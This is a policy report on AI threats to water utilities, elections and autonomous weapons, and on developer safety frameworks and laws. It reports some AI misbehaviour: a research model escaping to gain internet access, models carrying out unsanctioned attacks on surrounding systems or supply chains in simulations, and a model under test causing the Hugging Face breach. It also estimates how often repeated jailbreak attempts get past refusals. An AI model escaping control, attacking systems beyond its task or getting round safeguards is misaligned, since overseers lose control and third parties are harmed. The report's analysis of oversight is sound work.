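| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | AI models and engineers, through security companies | Anthropic has not said who covers the computing costs | A small first group of security companies |

The Water Watch Center is the best fit for a utility with no security staff, because outside companies do the monitoring. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that rural systems have severe funding shortages and ageing, insecure equipment. Monitoring can reveal an intruder, but the equipment still needs replacing.

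The White House began the Project Watershed 250 pilot on 31 August, and it should run until about the end of February 2027. Sabin (2026) reports in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* that lessons from the pilot will inform a possible expansion to other states. According to S&P Global, a June executive order had already directed federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.

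The foundation is contributing $10 million, or $20,000 for each of 500 utilities. About 97% of American utilities fall within its revenue limit of $100 million a year, as Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*. Even if all 500 places went to water systems, the scheme would reach only 1% of those in the country. None of these programmes has yet published results showing that intrusions fell.

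### Early access to the strongest models

AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In a month-long British government trial, staff from nine public bodies used AI models to search the government's published code. They made 407 findings, some of them critical. The models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, not counting the experts' time. Teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited them. But the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* warns that the models produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them.

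Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by offering them restricted models. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets vetted security workers use its models for tasks that the safeguards for ordinary users would block. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes its vetting programme, which has three levels of access.

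The original Glasswing partners were mostly large technology companies rather than small infrastructure operators. Suppliers of operational technology were annoyed at being left out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). In June Anthropic added partners in power, water and healthcare. Most of these were also large enough that a successful attack on one could affect more than 100 million people, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*.

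Starting with big suppliers makes sense because a village utility rarely writes software, so it would gain little from a model that searches code. It benefits more when the manufacturer of its controllers finds and fixes a flaw, provided that somebody then installs the update. Small utilities tend to fall behind on installing updates, and publishing an update can help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version.

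Anthropic (2026) concedes that Glasswing has not yet reduced risk enough, because finding flaws has become easier than checking and fixing them. Its newer infrastructure programme sends engineers and models to companies that already protect utilities, including Dragos and Rockwell Automation. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic has also offered help to more than half of the US states. But Sabin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it is unclear how partners will test and install fixes without interrupting a utility's service.

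### Software with proofs

Formal verification can rule out some flaws before anyone installs the software. It uses a mathematical proof to show that a stated kind of failure cannot happen on any input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing tries only a selection of inputs. A separate program checks every step of the proof, so users don't have to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

Formal verification used to take too much expert labour for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, free packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before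 a proof would work.

Each proof has limits. One shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size and for programs that do one thing at a time. A proof also can't protect a utility that never changes its default password, so it would not have stopped the simplest attacks on water utilities. Small operators could still benefit without spending anything if their suppliers build verified libraries into new equipment, but this will take a long time because controllers stay in service for decades.

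### Labels and provenance records

Election authorities have fewer technical defences. A common proposal is to tell voters which material AI made, using either a visible label or a provenance record. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing where the file came from and how it was edited. If someone changes the file, the signature no longer matches. But anyone can remove the record, for example by taking a screenshot, so a missing record doesn't show whether AI made the material.

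Some AI companies therefore also add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the image or sound itself. A watermark survives more editing, but people who run an open-weight generator on their own machines can often switch watermarking off. AI companies and platforms pay for these measures, and platforms have been slow to do their part. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight major platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

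The European Union's AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic content in a form that computers can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter duties for obvious satire and art. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but companies with generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, under a deal that EU negotiators reached in May, so it is too early to know how well companies comply. California will require large platforms to show users provenance data from January 2027.

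These rules will mostly affect people who obey the law. They could make an advertisement from a known party more honest, but a foreign operation that already hides behind invented names is unlikely to label its videos.

### Deepfake laws in court

At least 28 American states had laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2025. Most require a disclaimer, while some ban deceptive material for a period before the vote. Texas, for example, bans certain deepfake videos in the 30 days before an election.

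Federal courts have struck down several of these laws. California required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, but in August 2025 a judge ruled that this conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The same judge then struck down California's ban on distributing such content because it violated the constitutional right to free speech. One challenger had made a parody of Kamala Harris, and the disclaimer the law required would have filled his whole screen. A judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026. An appeals court declined to block Minnesota's law, but it based its decision on who had sued and how late, not on free speech.

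These rulings leave legislators little room to write an effective law, because a ban broad enough to cover most misleading material would also cover jokes and opinions. Laws against false information about when or how to vote may be easier to defend, because such claims are easy to check. The New Hampshire call that imitated President Biden also broke existing rules on telephone calls, so the federal regulator fined the consultant behind it $6 million without a new deepfake law.

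### Do labels and warnings work?

Labeling material as AI-generated can lower trust in it even when it is true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people less likely to believe or share a headline, whether it was true or false and whether AI or a human had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label.

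Labels also do little to weaken an argument. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested AI-written messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, and it made no significant difference whether participants thought an AI or a human expert had written them. This is reasonable if people are judging the argument rather than the author, but it means labelling a chatbot won't stop it from persuading voters.

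Video can influence even people who know it is fake. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing, and warned some of them beforehand that it was fake. They report that many participants still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including some who believed the warning.

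When only some fakes carry labels, viewers may trust the unlabeled ones more. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this "implied truth effect" in 2020 when they attached warnings to some false news headlines but not others. It could be a serious problem for political advertising, since most of the AI ads researchers found in the 2026 midterms had no disclaimer.

General warnings are more likely to cause distrust. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them tell fake political videos from real ones, and made them disbelieve real ones. The harm depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a voter sees 900 true posts and 100 false ones, and a warning lowers belief in the false ones from 40% to 30% and in the true ones from 70% to 67%. The voter believes 10 fewer false posts, but also 27 fewer true ones.

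More specific lessons work better. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques, such as presenting a false choice between two extremes. When tested within a day, viewers were about 5 percentage points better at recognising the techniques. The researchers did not measure whether the videos changed anyone's vote, and such lessons may be less useful against a chatbot that persuades with facts.

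Explaining how officials protect elections can also increase confidence in them, as John Carey and colleagues (2025) found in the United States and Brazil. In a follow-up experiment, the facts produced this increase, and adding a warning that false claims were coming had no further effect. Election offices can therefore explain their procedures before a vote without telling people to distrust what they see.

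### Finding operations and answering them

Officials can't respond to a covert operation until someone finds it. Since October 2025, EU law has allowed approved researchers to apply to a national regulator for large platforms' internal data. The platform must then provide the data at its own expense unless it successfully objects. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data under the same law. Access should make it easier to see who encountered an operation, but requests take time, so it will help more with later investigations than in the last week of a campaign.

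For that week, officials need to agree in advance on who will speak and what evidence they need. In Canada, five senior civil servants decide during a campaign whether to tell the public that an incident threatens a free and fair election. In April 2025, three weeks before the vote, Canadian officials disclosed that a WeChat account linked to the Chinese government was spreading material about Mark Carney. They judged that it did not threaten the election as a whole. Officials can therefore disclose an operation without annulling an election, though nobody knows whether the announcement changed what voters believed.

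The United States has reduced its capacity to protect elections. In 2025, the government disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and stopped funding a centre that shared security warnings among state and local election offices. States would now have to pay for a replacement.

Officials also need a way to answer false claims about the count. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine's record of each one, and continue to a full hand count if the evidence for the result is too weak. If the winner leads by one percentage point and the sample contains no errors, checking about 620 ballots limits the chance of confirming a wrong result to 5%. An audit can't undo covert persuasion, because a manipulated voter still casts a valid ballot, but it gives people a reason to trust the count even if they can't recognise a fake.

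## Rules for companies that develop AI

Utilities and election officials can limit the damage from a misused AI model, but its developer can act earlier, because it decides who may use the model and with what safeguards. The basic method is to test a new model for a dangerous ability and compare the result with a threshold set in advance. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or stops work on it. This is called an if-then commitment, and it fails if the tests miss a dangerous ability.

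Developers try to avoid this by testing under conditions that favour an attacker. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. They start with automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would cause concern, and can then ask experts to look more closely. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

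### How two developers treat hacking and manipulation

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for hacking ability. A model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards.

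In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. That definition requires thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so an election decided by covert persuasion could easily fall outside it. OpenAI still bans political campaigning with its products and investigates influence operations, and it argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

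Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps this threshold but calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm. The threshold contains no number, so staff have to judge what counts as substantial.

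Google DeepMind (2026) described how it tests AI models for manipulation. Researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or material that involves no AI. They then measure attitudes again and observe what people do. The design can show whether a model manipulates people without being instructed to, which most persuasion experiments cannot. Like those experiments, though, it does not measure how many voters an influence operation could reach.

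Google has a single threshold for hacking, which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm. Google recommends the same protection against theft for models that reach either this threshold or its manipulation threshold. It does not recommend more for manipulation, partly on the grounds that manipulation works slowly and society can defend itself. Romania's annulled election is a reason to doubt that manipulation works slowly, since the promotion of a candidate before the vote took about two weeks.

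Google's framework requires safeguards against misuse only when the company releases a model to outsiders, and it deals with models that act on their own in a separate section. The Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework also applies during development. This protects better against hacking, because the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a model that was still being tested.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. This brought harmful manipulation, including election interference, back into the risks that OpenAI's policies cover. The framework sets three tiers of severity for hacking but none for manipulation, which OpenAI plans to deal with mainly by monitoring use after release. There is a good argument for this, because monitoring can reveal how widely someone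 is using a model for propaganda and a laboratory test can't. But it also means OpenAI hasn't promised to act when a model reaches any particular level of persuasive ability.

Neither company's framework has a category for autonomous weapons.

### What the "Critical" rating changed

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of OpenAI's promise about Critical abilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

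That summer OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, continued smaller projects under stricter controls, and held back larger training runs for longer. It restarted the biggest run on 28 August. The framework allows a partial pause like this because OpenAI itself decides when it has specified adequate safeguards.

The rating still had drawbacks. The new monitoring needed about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and planned to include vetted defenders later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

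In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915^20). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI may notice and ban the account long before the twentieth. But refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker, so the monitoring matters a great deal.

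OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model escaped and gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and staff must review a model before the company uses it internally and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, saying that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

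Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because models were approaching capability levels the company had mostly imagined in 2023. The new version may well be stricter, but a company that can rewrite its commitments just as they start to restrict it could also weaken them.

### Laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still obey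 the Act.

The code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including hacking and harmful manipulation. That is why manipulation appears in OpenAI's second document.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely more on disclosure. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, while both were still bills, that state lawmakers had moved towards transparency and away from liability after the controversy over SB 1047. SB 53 also lets the state's attorney general fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. However, the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with reasons.

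| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with yearly revenue over $500 million | The same as California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
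| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The code's shortest deadline, two days, is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's fines can also be far larger than $1 million, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The EU could fine such a company $300 million.

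Another weakness of the state laws is their definition of an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. Under the state laws, most reportable incidents must involve actual harm, such as an injury. If thieves stole a frontier model, its developer might not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt, by which time much of the preparation window could be gone. The federal draft would drop the harm requirement, but it would also leave out a useful part of the state definition, which covers models that deceive their developers to escape control.

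### Voluntary agreements and pending bills

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should check.

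Congress has three major proposals before it, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power or limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
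| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, limits on how fast abilities may grow, and liability for developers |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest bill and the only one with support from both parties, though only one Republican backs it. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the length of hacking task that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. The delay is less dangerous because the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

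None of the three would override stronger state laws. That issue has divided supporters of federal rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (July 2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would cancel so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act began as part of the same effort, with sponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

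International agreements are even weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

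Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is not yet binding, and Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

These instruments cover the three harms very unevenly:

| Instrument | Attacks on infrastructure | Political manipulation | Autonomous weapons |
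|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's frameworks | Yes, with thresholds | Monitoring after release | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes, with a threshold | Yes, with an exploratory threshold | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Yes | No, since the Act exempts purely military systems |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Partly | No | Hardly at all |
| White House accord | Probably, depending on the standards | Unclear | Unclear |
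| Bills in Congress | Probably, through testing | Depends on the regulator | Unclear |
| Paris Call | Through testing and alerts | Only if signatories choose to test for it | Unclear |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted |

### Do open-weight and foreign models escape?

A common objection is that these rules bind a few careful companies while attackers use a model from somewhere else. This is a problem for California's SB 53, since the Chinese developer Z.ai's 2025 revenue was only about a fifth of the threshold for the law's main duties. The EU Act has no revenue test, and its exemption for open-source models does not cover those that pose a systemic risk. It could therefore apply to a powerful Chinese open-weight model that its developer offers in Europe, although fining the developer would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

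Careless developers exist in the United States as well as abroad. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades reflect its own view of good practice, but it placed Anthropic and OpenAI much higher by the same standards.

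Rules for AI developers can help even if they only slow the spread of dangerous abilities. Closed developers have been the first to produce the strongest hacking models, and AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" and urges governments to help defenders fix weaknesses before attackers can easily get the same abilities. The value of a few months' delay depends almost entirely on whether suppliers and utilities use it to repair their systems.

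Careless rivals can also lead careful companies to weaken their rules. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its own. OpenAI must first find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google also considers what other public models can already do. This makes sense, because refusing help that anyone can get elsewhere protects few people. But it means safeguards against a given ability will probably weaken once open-weight models have it. Google concedes that some of its measures will protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt similar ones.

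Slowing the spread of AI models helps much less with manipulation, since small open-weight models can already persuade people well. Rules for large developers could do more about a company that secretly biases its own chatbot. An auditor with access to the chatbot's instructions and training could look for a hidden political slant. The developers' frameworks focus on misuse by customers, so checking for a hidden slant would need a separate test.

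### Who checks the companies?

The other main objection is that companies assess themselves. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends whether to release a model, and the company's leaders can reject its advice, though a board committee oversees them. At Google, the decision belongs to what its framework calls "the appropriate governance function". A critical review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several of the changes but found little accountability to outsiders. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the 2025 version was not much of a commitment because it generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

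Companies sometimes rate their own models harshly. OpenAI gave Astra its most serious rating, which delayed a valuable product. Astra later succeeded on AISI's hardest test network, which suggests that the rating was right.

The record on Astra's behaviour is less reassuring. OpenAI built simulated tests in which a model could attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In the same month, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true because the tests were different, which is why someone other than the developer should choose some of the tests.

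OpenAI has begun to allow more outside scrutiny. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They can publish independently, and the arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest. But they work within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI could also end the arrangement. The auditors under the White House accord will have a similar problem, since the companies they check will hire them.

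Government evaluators would be more independent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government body might assess them faster than a new industry of private auditors could. But if CAISI has too few staff to keep up with every release, a legal duty to test models before release will either delay harmless ones or become a formality. Government testing can also be unsafe, as AISI's incident in July showed.

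OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and, until Congress acts, California bills on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors. Such rules can be good even if a company prefers them partly because they also bind its rivals.

If developers had to pay for severe harm, grading their own safety would be riskier for them, and they would have a reason to find problems that no regulator had thought to test for. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability would give a developer's other duties real consequences, but notes that nobody has yet turned the principle into a workable standard. Victims would have to prove that a particular model contributed to an attack, which investigators often can't do. A developer might also be unable to pay for a disaster costing $100 billion. Voters who had been covertly manipulated would struggle to show any financial loss.

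The SAFE AI Act avoids part of the problem of proof by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The developer's own records could often show what happened. The rule would suit incidents like the breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. It might not help a town if hackers shut down its water plant with a model's help, because the model would have done what its users intended.

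## Rules for autonomous weapons

The rules for AI developers barely cover autonomous weapons. Limits on these weapons come mainly from the law of armed conflict, each army's policy and sometimes a supplier's contract. Governments have been discussing new international rules since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to draw up a text by 2028, but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

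### What humanitarian law already requires

International humanitarian law puts three main duties on people who plan or carry out an attack. Distinction requires them to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to check the target, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

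These duties restrict autonomous weapons without mentioning them. Suppose a commander sends a Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, on a full nine-hour flight. The road beside the enemy radar is empty at launch, but six hours later a group of refugees stops there. A pilot might see them and call off the attack. The drone senses only the radar's signal, so it attacks. The commander therefore has to consider such changes before launch, and could limit the flight to half an hour or choose an area that civilians have left.

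The United States largely favours leaving each state to set its own controls in line with this law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a news site's summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. The argument for this view is that the law already forbids armies to use weapons they can't use lawfully, so a treaty would either repeat existing law or ban weapons that armies could use lawfully. Critics reply that the duties are too general to settle much in advance. One army may accept nine hours of searching near a town while another stops at half an hour, and outsiders would probably learn of the difference only after an attack.

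### Who answers for a wrongful attack?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity, because the programmers could not foresee it, the commander did not choose it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap. Criminal law has a similar problem, because most war crimes require intent, or at least recklessness, and a commander who launched the weapon in good faith had neither.

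The accountability gap is narrower than it sounds. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. A commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and still sends it into a town may well be reckless. Honest mistakes by people often go unpunished too. The United States paid compensation for the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, but no court convicted anyone.

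Honest mistakes that nobody could have foreseen remain a problem, and autonomy makes them worse because the same faulty software may be running in thousands of weapons. A new rule could help by making one named commander responsible for where a weapon operates, for how long and against what type of target, and requiring the army to record these decisions. Existing law doesn't spell out these requirements.

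### Four standards

The ICRC's proposal, which it published in 2021, is the most specific. Besides those that target people, it would ban any whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it wants four kinds of limit:

- targets that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars;
- a limited area, duration and number of attacks;
- use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
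- supervision by a person who can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

Many states support a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Some versions would ban only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which adds little because using such weapons is already illegal. Others would also ban weapons that operate outside human control.

Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013. It usually means that a person understands the weapon and the situation, has time to make a real decision and can intervene. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude rubber-stamping, such as the 20-second approvals in Gaza that Israeli officers described. But no government has agreed to a minimum decision time, and supporters disagree about whether someone who approves an area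 and a type of target, rather than each attack, has enough control.

The American standard is looser. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming objects are exempt from the review.

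| Standard | A drone that hunts radars in an empty desert | A drone that hunts soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposal | Allowed, within limits | Banned |
| Two-tier approach | Allowed, within limits | Depends on the version |
| Meaningful human control | Probably allowed if a person sets tight limits | Disputed in principle, though the Stop Killer Robots campaign wants a ban |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed after senior review | Allowed after senior review |

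President Trump ordered an update of the directive in a June 2026 memo (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). Trump signed the memo, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on 5 June, and it revoked some restrictions from the Biden administration (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. The 2023 text applies until a new version replaces it.

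### From the General Assembly to Geneva

Most countries want new rules. The UN General Assembly has voted on resolutions about autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

Russia voted against all three. The resolutions bind nobody, but they show that the American position hardened in 2025.

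The detailed talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a report in *The Guardian* that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Members agreed on a protocol in 2003, but it deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

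In October 2026, 50 states led by Ireland asked for a strict mandate to negotiate. According to Bot Mutiny, they planned 25 days of talks in 2027, ending in a draft protocol. The United States instead wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly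 objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

Governments therefore have two years to work out an instrument by consensus, but they have not agreed whether it will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she admitted that others might view it less favourably. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

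Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. The evidence against Russia is stronger for the final night, since *The Guardian* also attributes the collapse to Russian objections. Løvold reports that both countries had weakened the text earlier. Any member of the convention, including these two, can still block a binding protocol in 2028. The new mandate gives supporters a deadline and a forum for drafting a text, but they will probably need Russia and the United States to change their policies before it can become law within the convention.

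### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments discussed a treaty, the AI company Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's account.

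Anthropic argued that today's AI models were not reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, but it did not call for a permanent ban on such weapons. It also argued that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Officials also feared that Anthropic might disable its software. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, though the company suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

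Both sides had a reasonable point. An army can't depend on a tool that may refuse an order halfway through an operation, and a company that thinks its product will kill the wrong people has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Instead, Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

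The courts have split:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | Federal district court in San Francisco | Struck down one designation and blocked the two wider bans |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington, by 2 to 1 | Upheld the other designation, under a broader 2018 law |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She observed that the Pentagon kept trying to work with the company, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

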